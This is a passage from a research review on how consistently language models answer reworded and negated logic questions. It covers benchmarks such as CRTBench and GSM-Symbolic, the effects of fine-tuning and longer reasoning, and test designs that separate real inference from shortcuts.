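Reinforcement learning can reward consistency directly, as Jiang and Zhai did with their bonus for agreement between two versions of a question. *VeriLogic* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) rewards consistency within a single response. The model must try to prove a statement, try to prove its negation, and consider whether neither follows from the facts. Lean 4, a formal proof checker, verifies the two proofs. Each of the three lines of reasoning earns its own reward, partly for agreeing with the proof results and with the final answer. A model that reaches the right answer through a faulty proof therefore earns less reward than one whose proof is valid.

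Chen and colleagues report average gains on six logic benchmarks of 1.83% for Qwen3-8B, 6.39% for Qwen3-4B and 5.00% for Llama 3.1 8B over the strongest comparable methods. Making the model consider a statement and its negation side by side could plausibly help it give compatible answers when asked about each separately. But the reward doesn't depend on whether those separate answers are compatible, so the accuracy gains don't establish that the training makes them more so.

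### Do models learn to fail the same way?

In *Program-of-Thought Reveals LLM Abstraction Ceilings*, Zhou, Bardoliya and colleagues (2026) make the strongest claim that training can produce consistency without correctness. In program-of-thought prompting, a model writes a short program and a computer runs it to get the answer. This separates the method from the arithmetic. If two problems differ only in their numbers, the same program should solve both.

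Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on programs for GSM8K problems and tested it on 1,121 original problems and 6,701 variants with different numbers. They counted a "new error" whenever the model solved an original but failed at least one of its variants. Fine-tuning reduced new errors from 431 to 212, but the gap between accuracy on the originals and on the variants narrowed only from 14.4 to 13.7 points. They conclude that the model had become more consistent, including in how it fails, but not much more correct.

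The two results use different scoring rules. Some problems ask for a whole number, such as the fewest books someone must buy, but the model's program may return a fraction. Zhou and colleagues rounded such answers automatically when they counted the 431 and 212 errors, but not when they calculated the 14.4 and 13.7 points. The table shows these figures alongside the gaps with rounding and the number of families with every version right, both calculated from the published results.

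| Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on originals | 83.6% | 88.2% |
| Accuracy on variants | 69.2% | 74.6% |
| Gap | 14.4 points | 13.7 points |
| Accuracy on variants, with rounding | 76.0% | 83.1% |
| Gap, with rounding | 7.6 points | 5.2 points |
| New errors, with rounding | 431 | 212 |
| Families with every version right, with rounding | about 506 (45%) | about 777 (69%) |
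| Families with every version wrong, with rounding | 20 | 48 |

With rounding, the gap shrank by nearly a third. A model should arguably know to round, and Zhou and colleagues treat the failure to do so as a real weakness. But even without rounding, accuracy rose by about five points on both originals and variants, so the gap stayed much the same.

The gap also can't show how errors are distributed. Zhou and colleagues' "all-variants accuracy" is an average over single variants and, despite its name, doesn't require a model to get every variant right. Strict consistency can be calculated from their other figures. Before training, the model solved about 937 originals but failed at least one variant of 431 of them, which leaves about 506 families with every version right. After training, there were about 777. Without rounding, the number rises from about 368 to 641.

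Consistency therefore rose by 24 points. If errors were independent, the gain in accuracy would have raised it by about 13 points, so the model's right answers also became more concentrated in the same families. Zhou and colleagues are right that more families had every version wrong (48, up from 20), but the number with every version right grew by nearly ten times as much. Mistral 7B changed in the same direction, with about 175 more families entirely right and 46 more entirely wrong.

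The answer key is also wrong for about 8% of the GSM8K variants, so even a perfect model could show a gap of up to eight points. Zhou and colleagues say that removing these items changes the gaps only modestly, but they give no figures.

Their evidence that the improvement is narrow is more convincing. On MATH, a harder set of problems, Llama's new errors rose from 139 to 141 and its accuracy on the original problems fell by about one point. When it solved GSM8K problems with a written chain of thought instead of a program, new errors fell only from 611 to 584. The training taught Llama to write reliable programs for one kind of problem.

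### Higher accuracy with lower consistency

Three of these experiments include a case where training raised accuracy but lowered consistency. The drop in consistency was by far the largest when Vicuna was trained on affirmative sentences, which raised its accuracy on such sentences from about 81% to 96%. Before training, Vicuna got both sentences right in at least 68% of the pairs made up of a real fact and its negation, and so in at least 34% of all pairs. Afterwards it got fewer than 7% of negated sentences right, so it got at most 7% of pairs right.

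With negated sentences included, Vicuna's accuracy fell from 58% to about 40%. The gain appears only on a test without negation, but many benchmarks barely test negation either. Rezaei and Blanco cite research by Hossain and colleagues, who found that common language-understanding datasets contain few negations and that removing them often leaves the right answer unchanged.

Fine-tuning Llama 3.2 3B on varied solutions, as Yao and colleagues did, had a similar but smaller effect. Compared with plain fine-tuning, it raised accuracy on ordered problems from 77.6% to 79.6%, but the share of problems solved in both the ordered and reversed versions fell from at least 35.9% to at most 32.9%, again assuming that the problems are the same. Seeing more solutions to ordered problems apparently made the model rely more on the order. Llama 3.2 1B didn't show this effect, and its accuracy rose in every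 order.

In the third case, accuracy rose even though it was measured on every version of the questions. Rezaei and Blanco's polarity exercise raised BERT-base's accuracy on *CONDAQA* from 45.4% to 47.2%, while consistency fell from 3.4% to 2.7%. They call the fall marginal, and it may be due to chance. Consistency rose from 40.5% to 45.9% on pairs where the edit only reworded the negation, but fell from 14.1% to 12.0% where the edit removed it. BERT-base seems to have become more likely to repeat its answer whatever the passage said, which brought its scores closer to those of a model that always answers "No".

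## What longer reasoning changes

A model can also become more consistent without further training if it works through a question in writing before it answers. This helps when the written steps reduce differently worded questions to the same problem. But the model can still misread the wording and carry that mistake through the steps, or conclude "Cannot be determined" when the facts settle the answer.

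### One problem behind five questions

One question in the window family is "Is it not the case that Anna does not close the window?" To answer immediately, a model has to cancel the two negations and apply the rule about rain in a single pass through its layers. If it writes out its reasoning first, it can note that the negations cancel and that the question is whether Anna closes the window. It then has only to apply the rule about rain, as it would for the base question.

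Let a be the chance that the model solves the underlying problem, and r the chance that it translates a reworded version into that problem correctly. Suppose that it solves the problem the same way every time, that translation errors are independent, and that each one leads to a wrong answer. For a base question with four reworded versions:

consistency = a × r^4

If a is 95% and the translation is perfect, consistency is also 95%, because the five answers are right or wrong together. Consistency falls to 88% if the model mistranslates one version in 50, and to 77% if it mistranslates one in 20. Better translation can therefore raise consistency a lot even if the model gets no better at the underlying logic.

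The translation still starts from the question's wording. If the model drops one "not" when it restates the question, the answer will be wrong even if every later step is valid. Longer reasoning also leaves more room for far-fetched exceptions, such as the possibility that the window may already have been closed. If the test allows "Cannot be determined", an exception like this can lead the model to abstain when it would otherwise have answered correctly.

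### Five versions of 350 questions

The most direct test is Gu and Chen's benchmark, CRTBench. It has 350 families, 50 for each of seven topics: "if" statements, syllogisms, chains of several inferences, quantifiers ("all" and "some"), nested negations, De Morgan's laws, and fallacies. De Morgan's laws include the rule that "not both" means "at least one is not". An example of a fallacy is concluding that an animal is a dog because it is a mammal.

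Every family includes a double negation and a negated question. The other two depend on the group: 300 families have a passive version, 290 a contrapositive, 60 a rewritten quantifier and 50 a rewording based on De Morgan's laws. The table shows the results from April 2026, with Gu and Chen's score for four of the rewordings. "High" means Gu and Chen set reasoning effort to high, and they set it to none for the other GPT-5.4 rows.

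| Model | Base accuracy | Consistency | Contrapositive | Double negation | Negation | Passive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 98.9% | 60.3% | 72.4% | 84.6% | 94.6% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, high | 96.0% | 85.4% | 94.5% | 92.3% | 94.0% | 98.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.9% | 86.6% | 93.8% | 93.1% | 98.6% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5.4, high | 92.9% | 86.6% | 93.4% | 95.4% | 92.3% | 99.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.1% | 86.9% | 92.8% | 93.1% | 96.9% | 94.0% |
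| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.9% | 89.4% | 95.9% | 96.0% | 98.6% | 94.3% |
| o4-mini | 98.6% | 96.9% | 98.6% | 98.0% | 99.1% | 99.7% |

GPT-5.4-mini has higher base accuracy than Claude Sonnet 4 but lower consistency. The difference in consistency is 26.6 points, far more than the sampling error of about five points. Part of the gap between GPT-5.4-mini's accuracy and its consistency comes from the size of the families, but both models were tested on the same families.

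Gu and Chen conclude that logical changes, not surface changes, cause the inconsistency. That fits GPT-5.4-mini, which scored 26 points lower on contrapositives than on passives. It doesn't fit Claude Sonnet 4, which scored about the same on both, or Gemini 2.5 Flash, which did slightly worse on passives.

The labels also cover very different edits. When the base question is whether cats are mammals, the "contrapositive" is whether someone who claimed that cats are not mammals would be incorrect. In the dog example, the base question is whether the animal is necessarily a dog, and the "negation" is whether we can rule out that it is a dog. The right answer to both dog questions is "No", so a model could pass by giving the same answer twice. The score for one label and the consistency of a whole family therefore both average over easy and hard edits.

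### More reasoning effort

With high effort, the number of families that GPT-5.4-mini got entirely right rose from 211 to 299. Its score rose by 22 points on contrapositives and 8 on double negations, but barely changed on passives. This pattern is consistent with the written steps mainly improving the translation of negated forms. The model also got ten fewer base questions right, so a benchmark with only those questions would have shown a decline.

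GPT-5.4 got 303 families right at both settings, but not the same ones:

| Group | Consistency, no reasoning | Consistency, high effort |
|---|---|---|
| "If" statements | 86% | 100% |
| Syllogisms | 94% | 94% |
| De Morgan's laws | 100% | 100% |
| Quantifiers | 92% | 20% |
| Chains of inferences | 100% | 100% |
| Nested negation | 50% | 94% |
| Fallacies | 84% | 98% |

Three groups gained a total of 36 families, and the quantifier group lost 36. These changes happen to cancel exactly because of how many questions of each kind the benchmark contains. With half as many quantifier families, high effort would have raised consistency from about 86% to 92%.

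A model can also be equally consistent in two settings but less accurate in one. GPT-5.4 failed 47 families both without reasoning and with high effort, but the published results imply that it answered at least 95.7% of all 1,750 questions correctly without reasoning and at most 92.8% with high effort. With high effort, it made more errors in each failed family.

Asking for reasoning in the prompt had almost no effect. When Gu and Chen told the models to think step by step about the logical structure, GPT-5.4-mini's consistency rose from 60.3% to 61.7%, and GPT-5.4's didn't change at either setting. They take this to mean that the inconsistency reflects the models' capabilities rather than the prompting. But higher effort raised GPT-5.4-mini's consistency by 25 points, so it can handle many of these rewordings when it reasons more. The instruction may have added little reasoning, since the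 ordinary prompt only asked for the final answer on a new line and so already left room for some working. Gu and Chen don't report how long the replies were. On *CONDAQA*, solved examples with written reasoning did raise an older model's consistency.

OpenAI's o4-mini, which always reasons before it answers, came close to the ideal case in which consistency equals accuracy. Gu and Chen suggest that models built for reasoning avoid GPT-5.4's trade-off, but o4-mini is only one model, and it differs from GPT-5.4 in other ways too. Training for reasoning doesn't seem to be enough if the model has to answer at once. When Hasan and colleagues turned reasoning off in a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, it answered "Yes" to 98.3% of the negated questions in their comparison of "incorrect" and "not correct". A model trained to write out its reasoning may do unusually badly without it, so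 this result isn't a fair measure of what it learned from that training.

### Abstentions and reversals

GPT-5.4's errors on the quantifier questions were all abstentions. With high reasoning effort, it answered 131 of the 250 questions correctly and replied "Cannot be determined" to the other 119. Without reasoning, it made only five errors.

An abstention can still be inconsistent with another answer, because "Yes" and "Cannot be determined" can't both be right for equivalent questions. But unlike a reversal, a mistaken abstention makes no false claim about the matter itself, only about what the facts show. A doctor who asks whether a drug is safe loses time if the answer is an unwarranted "Cannot be determined", but may harm a patient if it is a wrong "Yes".

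A model that abstained on all five versions of every question would be coherent but unhelpful, and its consistency would be 0%. GPT-5.4 mostly didn't do this. It abstained on 24 of the 50 base questions, 38 of the double negations, 26 of the negated questions and 26 of the rewritten quantifiers, but on only five of the 50 remaining questions (one per family). It can therefore have abstained on every version in at most five of the 40 families it failed. In the other 35 or more, it answered at least one version correctly and abstained on another, so whether it abstained depended on the wording.

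Some of the abstentions may be defensible. In modern logic, "All the unicorns in the garden are white" is true if the garden has no unicorns, so it doesn't imply that some unicorn in the garden is white. If the answer key treats inferences like this as valid, a careful reasoner might still abstain. Measuring agreement among annotators might have exposed such disputes. Even so, a model that followed the modern reading should have abstained on every equivalent version.

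The problem may also be smaller than the number of failures suggests, since a few template phrases could account for most of the 40 failed families. Gu and Chen used one main prompt, and adding a sentence to explain when to answer "Cannot be determined" might have changed the result considerably.

Whether high effort helped GPT-5.4 depends on how one counts abstentions. The consistency score counts them as wrong answers, and it is 86.6% both with high effort and without reasoning. If only reversals counted as failures, GPT-5.4 would have passed at least 343 of the 350 families (98%) with high effort and at least 307 (88%) without reasoning. The second figure could be higher, because Gu and Chen don't say how many errors outside the quantifier group were abstentions.

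The scores for single rewordings seem to follow a different rule from the one Gu and Chen describe, which is the share of families in which the model got both the base question and the reworded one right. At high effort, GPT-5.4 wrongly abstained on 38 of 350 double negations, so it got at most 312 (89.1%) right, yet its published score is 95.4%. That score would fit a rule that counts matching answers, including two abstentions. If so, high effort raised agreement on double negations from 93.1% to 95.4%, while the share answered correctly fell from at least 92.0% to at most 89.1%.

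### When longer reasoning makes answers worse

Longer reasoning can also go wrong by giving weight to irrelevant information, which the quantifier questions didn't contain. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) designed tasks on which models do worse as they write more. In one, the model reads that you have an apple and an orange, with a 61% probability that they are of two particular varieties, and must say how many fruits you have. The answer is always two. Other versions add a snippet of computer code, and each question has one to five such distractions.

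In some runs, the researchers asked the models for more or less reasoning. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little or no reasoning. With long reasoning, its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% on questions with irrelevant probabilities and to about 80% on questions with irrelevant code. OpenAI's o3 held steady on the probability questions and improved on the code questions, so longer reasoning doesn't lower accuracy in every model.

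In other runs, Gema and colleagues let the models decide how much to write, collected five replies to each question and sorted them by length. On questions with five irrelevant probabilities, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy was about 70% for the shortest replies and 30% for the longest. This is weaker evidence that longer reasoning reduces accuracy, because a model may write more when it has already made a mistake. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy did not drop this way when the researchers set the amount of reasoning.

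Another task, predicting students' grades from facts about them, involves superficial correlations directly. As the models reasoned for longer, they moved from sensible expectations about what affects grades to plausible but misleading features. Solved examples in the prompt largely corrected this, presumably because they showed which features went with high grades.

Gema and colleagues looked for tasks with this weakness, so their results don't show how common it is. Accuracy stayed high with longer reasoning on ordinary arithmetic benchmarks, including GSM8K. It also declined little on tasks from the Inverse Scaling Prize, the competition that selected NeQA. Gema and colleagues didn't score question families, but a plain counting question and the same question with a distraction form a family, so a model that gets only the first right is inconsistent.

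Models can also keep relying on presentation when they reason. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) tested how four models judged sources with reasoning on and off. When no other source agreed with a source, a plausible-looking account of its methods influenced the models in both modes. With reasoning on, this effect, as measured by the study's index, rose from 0.11 to 0.24 in Qwen3 32B and from 0.48 to 0.53 in Claude Sonnet 4.5, but fell slightly from 0.35 to 0.33 in Claude Haiku 4.5. In both modes, impossible statistics affected each model's judgement in much the same way as valid ones.

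Results on other tasks are mixed. In *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, reasoning improved consistency under paraphrase on GSM8K but lowered it on MMLU for one model. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) found that reasoning made judgements less dependent on people's demographic group in three of five models and more dependent in none. These moral judgements have no answer key, so this is a gain in coherence rather than accuracy. Average reasoning length ranged from 33 tokens per question for Claude to 2,639 for Qwen3.5, so switching reasoning on doesn't mean the same thing for every model.

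On *SyntaxBench* (2026), a test of operations on letters and strings, Qwen3.6-27B's accuracy with one solved example fell from 89.9% without reasoning to 81.9% with it. The paper suggests that the written steps add variation in form to tasks the model can already do, so the drop may have little to do with logic.

The evidence on negation from newer models is thin. In *BrainBench*, Tang (2026) gave GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 100 brainteasers. Reasoning raised each model's overall accuracy by about three points, but GPT-5.4 lost 13.3 points on questions about negations and exceptions, and Claude Opus 4.6 lost 20 points on questions about scope. Tang calls this overthinking, but each category has only five questions. Tang also reports ten runs per question in one place and 300 replies per model in another, which would mean three runs per question. The percentages fit three runs, in which case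 the drops would be two and three answers out of 15 and could easily be chance.

### Newer models

If longer reasoning and better training help overall, newer models should be more stable. Wu and colleagues tested 26 models, the newest of which include GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They put a neutral sentence on the same topic before high-school statistics questions and compared each model's answers with and without it, using 30 samples of each. They report that the answers of models released later tended to shift less.

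They conclude that newer models are becoming more credible, but stable answers can be wrong. Even a model that guesses gets a perfect stability score if its odds are the same with and without the extra sentence. On this benchmark, stability was also a poor guide to which answers were right. The added sentences don't change the logical form of a question, so the trend may be weak evidence about negation. It also doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, since newer models differ from older ones in many other ways.

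A different measure shows no steady improvement in consistency from one version to the next. Mancoridis and Hitzig included six tests in which a model gives examples or properties of a concept and then judges its own output. Agreement, corrected for chance, averages 83% for GPT-5, 88% for GPT-5.1 and 78% for GPT-5.2. The differences are small and may be partly noise.

A limited search found no comparable consistency scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra or Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, though some may exist. The closest evidence on recent models is the test by Bao and colleagues, in which GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 made almost no errors on nested negations once the prompt defined "not". GPT-5.4's 50% on nested negation without reasoning is therefore a poor guide to what these newer models can do when they work through the rules. Bao and colleagues didn't test "all" and "some", so it is unclear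 whether newer models abstain on quantifier questions as GPT-5.4 did.

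## Test designs that separate reasoning from shortcuts

GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 can get every question on a test right, but a perfect score doesn't show how they did it. To find out, testers need questions on which a shortcut and the real inference lead to different answers. Each method of writing such questions blocks some shortcuts but misses others, so a good test combines several methods.

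### Edited and mirrored questions

Researchers who knew each dataset well wrote the edits for Gardner and colleagues' contrast sets. They kept the edits small so that any cues in the original stayed in place while the right answer changed. In DROP, a reading test about numbers and dates, questions about the order of two events usually follow the order of the passage, so a model can do well by picking the event that comes first in the text. The editors swapped the events in the question or the passage, or swapped their dates. On a score that gives partial credit, a model trained on DROP scored 79.9% on the original questions, 54.2% on the edited ones, and 47.3% on those where the edit reordered events.

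The editors worked without looking at any model's errors, because edits chosen to defeat one model would be a poor test of others. For most datasets, an edit took one to three minutes. To check that the edits hadn't simply made the questions harder, members of the team answered questions that colleagues had edited:

| Dataset | People, original and edited | Model, original and edited |
|---|---|---|
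| IMDb (film reviews) | 94.3% → 93.9% | 93.8% → 84.2% |
| PERSPECTRUM (opinions) | 91.5% → 90.3% | 90.3% → 85.7% |
| Quoref (who or what a passage refers to) | 95.2% → 88.4% | 70.5% → 55.4% |
| ROPES (causes and effects) | 76.0% → 73.0% | 47.7% → 32.5% |

People's scores dropped less than the model's on every dataset, although harder questions may explain some of the model's drop on Quoref. Contrast sets can rule out a shortcut that depends only on features the edits leave unchanged, but not shortcuts the editors didn't think of.

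Mirroring is more systematic. For every question in which a cue goes with one answer, the tester adds a question in which the same cue goes with the other, so the cue alone doesn't predict the correct answer. Niven and Kao did this by negating each claim and swapping the warrants.

Mirroring can still leave a shortcut that combines cues from the claim and the warrants. Suppose that every original claim is affirmative and that in 60% of the original questions only the right warrant contains "not", while in the other 40% only the wrong one does. After mirroring, a model could learn to pick the warrant with "not" when the claim is affirmative and the one without it when the claim is negated. It would get both versions of 60% of the original questions right without understanding any argument. Training on mirrored questions can teach this rule, so a mirrored test is most informative for a model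 that hasn't trained on them.

### Questions with the decisive part removed

Testers can also delete the information that settles the answer, such as "It is raining" in the window family. If a model still matches the original answer key more often than chance, as Clarke and colleagues found with CLadder, the remaining text must partly predict the key. But a model that can answer from the remaining text may not do so when given the whole question. A score at chance doesn't rule out shortcuts either, because a shortcut may depend on the deleted and remaining text together.

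The other way to score such questions is to count "Cannot be determined" as the right answer. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) tested four models, among them o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on problems made unanswerable in five ways, including leaving out an essential quantity, citing made-up evidence and adding an impossible premise. The models reliably flagged missing quantities and made-up evidence, but all four did badly on impossible premises, usually calculating an answer anyway.

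A model that ignores the impossible part of a problem may be following a familiar procedure without checking whether it applies. It may also have noticed the flaw and answered anyway, as many people would. Each unanswerable question needs a matching answerable one, because otherwise a model that objected to every question would get full marks.

### New names and numbers

If a model has memorised a benchmark's answers, changing the numbers in the problems should lower its score. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates with blanks for names and numbers, then made 50 versions of each. For 21 of the 25 models they tested, the score on the original problems was above the centre of the range of scores on the new versions. Accuracy fell more when the numbers changed than when the names did, and it fell by up to 65% when a problem included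 an extra clause that seemed relevant but wasn't. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that the models were trying to reproduce steps from their training data rather than reasoning logically.

Mirzadeh and colleagues also stressed how much scores varied between the 50 sets of 100 problems. For Gemma 2 9B, the best and worst sets were more than 12 points apart. But this spread alone is weak evidence about reasoning, because a model that gets 80% of problems right, with its errors scattered at random, would have a standard error of 4 points on each set and a gap of about 18 points between the best and worst of 50.

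The drop from old problems to new ones is also less certain than it first seemed. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the models with a statistical method that allows for some templates being harder than others, and found a significant change in only eight. The new problems also contained larger numbers than the originals. When Długosz and colleagues accounted for this, the change was no longer significant in four of the eight.

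The researchers then changed the form of the solved examples in the prompt. For phi-2, a small model, the drop disappeared when it wrote a short program to do the arithmetic, which suggests that the drop came from trouble with large numbers. Only two models, Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral 7B, seemed to rely purely on patterns from training. But with only 100 original problems, a real drop of a few points can easily fail to reach significance, so the 12 models without a significant drop may have had a real one too. All 20 models were older open models with fewer than 30 billion parameters.

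A test can also be too small to show anything. *INDUCTION* (2026), a benchmark on which models write logical formulas, replaced the symbols in 30 problems with nonsense words such as "Blorp". Gemini 3's correct answers fell from 12 to 10, and GPT-5.2's rose from 20 to 22. If only two answers changed for each model, both would change in the same direction half the time by chance.

Problems regenerated from a template rule out recall of particular answers. But they keep the template's sentence patterns, including any cues in them, and a model may have learned a procedure that works only for that type of problem.

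### Forms withheld from training

After training on negated questions, a model may do better on similar questions because it has learned what they look like. Testers can check this by keeping some forms of question out of training and then testing the model on them. In the study by García-Ferrero and colleagues, Vicuna did much worse on some withheld forms than on the trained ones, and so did the small model that Bao and colleagues fine-tuned.

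If a model does well on a form withheld from training, it isn't relying on a rule that fits only the trained forms. But the test works only if the shortcut that training is most likely to teach fails on the withheld form. If a model has learned to flip its answer whenever it sees "not", a new sentence with one "not" won't expose the shortcut, but a double negation will. Testers also rarely know what a model saw in pretraining, so a form missing from the fine-tuning data may still have appeared there.

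### Training on false arithmetic

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Hidden Reasoning Process of Large Language Models by Misleading Them*, taught models false rules so that the models couldn't have memorised the expected answers during pretraining. For example, a model that has learned from bare sums that 4 + 6 = 12 should also answer 12 when asked how many cows a farmer with four has after buying six more.

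One experiment changed what the digits mean, so that "4" stood for 3, "3" for 2, and so on. In this code, 33 × 4 = 77 means 22 × 3 = 66. After training on about 3,000 examples, models with 3 to 8 billion parameters got more than 90% of new calculations right, and generally more than 80% of word problems, though the training included no word problems. Chen and colleagues noticed that a model could do this by converting the numbers at the start and converting the answer back at the end, whatever the operation.

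The researchers therefore changed the operations. In one version, addition gave a + b + k and subtraction gave a − b − k, with k fixed at 3, 5 or 7, so the model had to recognise whether the story called for adding or subtracting. The models had to answer without writing any steps, because writing "4 + 6 =" would have turned the word problem back into a training example. They transferred these rules to word problems too. Qwen2-VL-7B, which can read images, also applied the false rules to pictures of sums, with 91.5% accuracy compared with 96.0% under the ordinary rules.

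This is good evidence against simple recall, but a model could still use a shortcut to find the ordinary answer and then add k. The rule a² + b prevents this because it can't be calculated from the ordinary sum alone. On that rule, Llama 3.1 8B did 20 points worse on word problems than on bare sums, and Llama 3.2 3B did 62 points worse. The method is weaker evidence against reliance on cues in the wording, because the word problems came from only a few templates per operation and a phrase such as "buys more" may have been enough to identify addition.

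### Checks without an answer key

To use any of these designs, testers must know the right answer, or at least that there isn't one. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, asked how to test a model when nobody knows the answer, perhaps because the model is better at the task than any person. Its answers may still have to fit together logically. If a model gives a team a 50% chance of winning a tournament, it must give the team at least a 50% chance of getting past the group stage. If it doesn't, at least one forecast is wrong, although the check can't show which.

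The first test used chess, where programs are far stronger than people. If a position has no pawns and neither side can castle, rotating the board changes nothing about the game. Yet Leela Chess Zero, which scores positions from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win), changed its score by more than 0.1 in 6.1% of 200,000 such positions, and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%, or about 180. Letting it search eight times as many moves reduced failures by a factor of 3 to 6.6. Deliberately looking for failures found up to nine times as many as random sampling.

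They also asked GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, now old models, for forecasts. The probabilities of an event and its negation should add up to 100%, and paraphrases should get the same probability. Quantities such as the number of people who have climbed Everest can't fall over time. Bayes' rule requires that P(A given B) × P(B) equals P(B given A) × P(A). The table shows the share of cases that violated these rules by more than 0.2 on the study's scale. For the last column, they told GPT-4 to work out the opposite question and answer both together.

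| Check | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 | GPT-4, prompted about negation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 52.6% | 10.9% | 2.9% |
| Paraphrase | 30.8% | 12.5% | 17.3% |
| Change over time | 42.0% | 16.0% | not tested |
| Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% | 68.6% |

The prompt nearly eliminated GPT-4's violations of the negation check but didn't help with the other checks. Fluri and colleagues call this a small piece of evidence that improving one kind of consistency need not improve another. Consistency appeared to decline on paraphrase and Bayes' rule, but only by about five cases each, out of 104 and 51 questions respectively, so the declines may be due to chance. The lack of clear improvement is more informative. A training method that targets one check still needs to be tested on the others.

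The high figures for Bayes' rule are partly due to the scale. Its violation score is the square root of the difference between the two products, so a difference of just over 4 percentage points counts as a violation above 0.2. For negation, the total has to be off by more than 20 points to exceed 0.2.

In a third test, GPT-3.5-turbo decided whether to grant suspects bail. For 78 of 1,560 suspects (5%), it refused bail at first but granted it when the same suspect was given a worse criminal record. Fluri and colleagues suggest that it did better here than on forecasts because each case had only a few features, which makes it easy to apply a simple rule consistently, even if the rule is a bad one.

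### Six benchmarks in other words

*On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 34 models answered consistently when questions were reworded. GPT-4o mini wrote five paraphrases of each of about 53,000 multiple-choice questions from six well-known benchmarks, including MMLU. On average, the models changed their answer at least once on 15% to 30% of the questions, depending on the benchmark.

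Most models also scored lower on the paraphrases. On MMLU, 28 of the 34 scored lower, five scored about the same and one scored higher. The ranking of the models hardly changed. Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated, was above 0.9 on every benchmark. The original questions are therefore mostly reliable for telling which of two models scores higher, but the scores themselves are probably too high.

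Accuracy and consistency were positively correlated among models with more than 15 billion parameters (0.79) but negatively correlated among smaller ones (−0.51). Lunardi and colleagues found it hard to explain why the small models that changed their answers least were so often wrong, but their published accuracies suggest a reason. Six of the small models score almost identically on all six benchmarks, between 22% and 27%, as they would if each always chose the same option number. A model that did this would never change its answer and would be right about a quarter of the time.

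The paraphrases are a weak point of the study because they had only been validated automatically, with manual checks still planned. A paraphrase that accidentally changes a question's meaning usually lowers a good model's score, so some of the drop may come from errors in GPT-4o mini's paraphrases. GPT-4o mini was also instructed to avoid negations, so the results are little help in judging how models handle them. A question such as "Which of these is *not* a mammal?" is hard to reword under that instruction without changing its meaning.

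### How a test can mislead

Other edits can go wrong in the same way. Golsefid accepted a rewritten problem only if it kept the original numbers and passed checks of its meaning by language models. Those models may misread the same sentences as the models being tested. People can check a sample to estimate how many bad edits remain.

Wrong labels lower consistency scores more than accuracy scores. If 2% of the labels are wrong and the errors are independent, a perfect model scores 98% on accuracy but only about 90% on consistency in families of five. At 8%, roughly the error rate in the GSM8K variants that Zhou and colleagues used, its consistency would be 66%.

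With negation, a label can be right under one reading of the question and wrong under another. Bao and colleagues give an example with four rules: A is true if B is, B is true if C isn't, C is true if D isn't, and D is true if B isn't. No assignment of "true" and "false" satisfies the last three rules together. Whether A is true then depends on the reading. The answer is "No" if A has to be true in at least one consistent assignment, but "Yes" if it has to be true in *every* consistent assignment, because there are none in which it is false.

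Some answers count as wrong only because of their format. When Długosz and colleagues reworded the solved examples in their prompt, Llama 3 8B's accuracy fell sharply and many of its answers were empty. Counting unreadable answers separately distinguishes them from faulty logic and shows when training has improved only the format.

Models that sample their answers at random can contradict themselves even if the wording doesn't affect them. If a model with a 95% chance of being right each time were asked the same question five times, it would get all five answers right only 77% of the time. Fluri and colleagues tested for this by repeating identical questions, and found that randomness accounted for less than 20% of the larger violations in their paraphrase test.

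*CONDAQA* showed that people aren't perfectly consistent either, so the fair comparison for a model is people's score on the same test, not 100%.

### Is it a failure of language or of reasoning?

A model that fails on a contrapositive may have misread the sentence and then reasoned correctly from that misreading. The source of the error makes no difference to someone who relies on the answer, but it matters for choosing a remedy and for any claim that models can't reason.

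Some errors seem to come from how models interpret language, and others from faulty reasoning. The three strong models that regularly gave Hasan and colleagues the opposite of the expected answer to "Is it *not correct* that …?" had probably understood the phrase differently. Qwen2.5-Coder 32B made far fewer errors on Bao and colleagues' rules when it only had to translate them and a solver did the rest. It could evidently read the rules, so most of its errors must have come from working through them. OpenAI's o4-mini also often made a reasoning mistake, treating a value as false after correctly working out that a loop of rules left it undefined.

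Testers can separate language errors from reasoning errors by giving the same problem in symbols as well as in words. If a model solves the symbolic version and fails the verbal one, the difficulty is in the language. If it fails both, better reading alone won't fix the failure, provided the model knows the symbols.

A consistent model may also be consistently wrong. The strict consistency score accounts for this when an answer key exists, but coherence checks without a key do not. For example, a forecaster that answers "50%" to everything passes the checks on negation, paraphrase and Bayes' rule, but is useless. Coherence checks are therefore best combined with some questions whose answers are known or will be known later.

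### A worked protocol

Suppose a team has fine-tuned a model on questions paired with their negations and wants to know whether the model's reasoning improved. The steps below use the window family as a pattern, and all the results are invented.

The team writes 75 templates and fills each in six times with new names and events, which gives 450 families. None of the templates appears in training. Half the base questions have the answer "Yes" and half "No", so that after negation "not" appears equally often with each answer. Two people check every label independently, and the team drops any question they disagree on.

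**Divide the forms.** Training includes the base question, the passive and the single negation. The double negation and the contrapositive appear only in the test, as does a version without the fact that it is raining, for which the right answer is "Cannot be determined". Each form exposes a different shortcut:

| Shortcut | Form on which it fails |
|---|---|
| Ignore every "not" in the question | Single negation |
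| Flip the answer once if the question contains any "not" | Double negation |
| Use an "if" rule only in the direction in which it is written | Contrapositive |
| Assume that the condition of the rule is met | Fact removed |

Flipping once is the main danger, because it works on every trained form.

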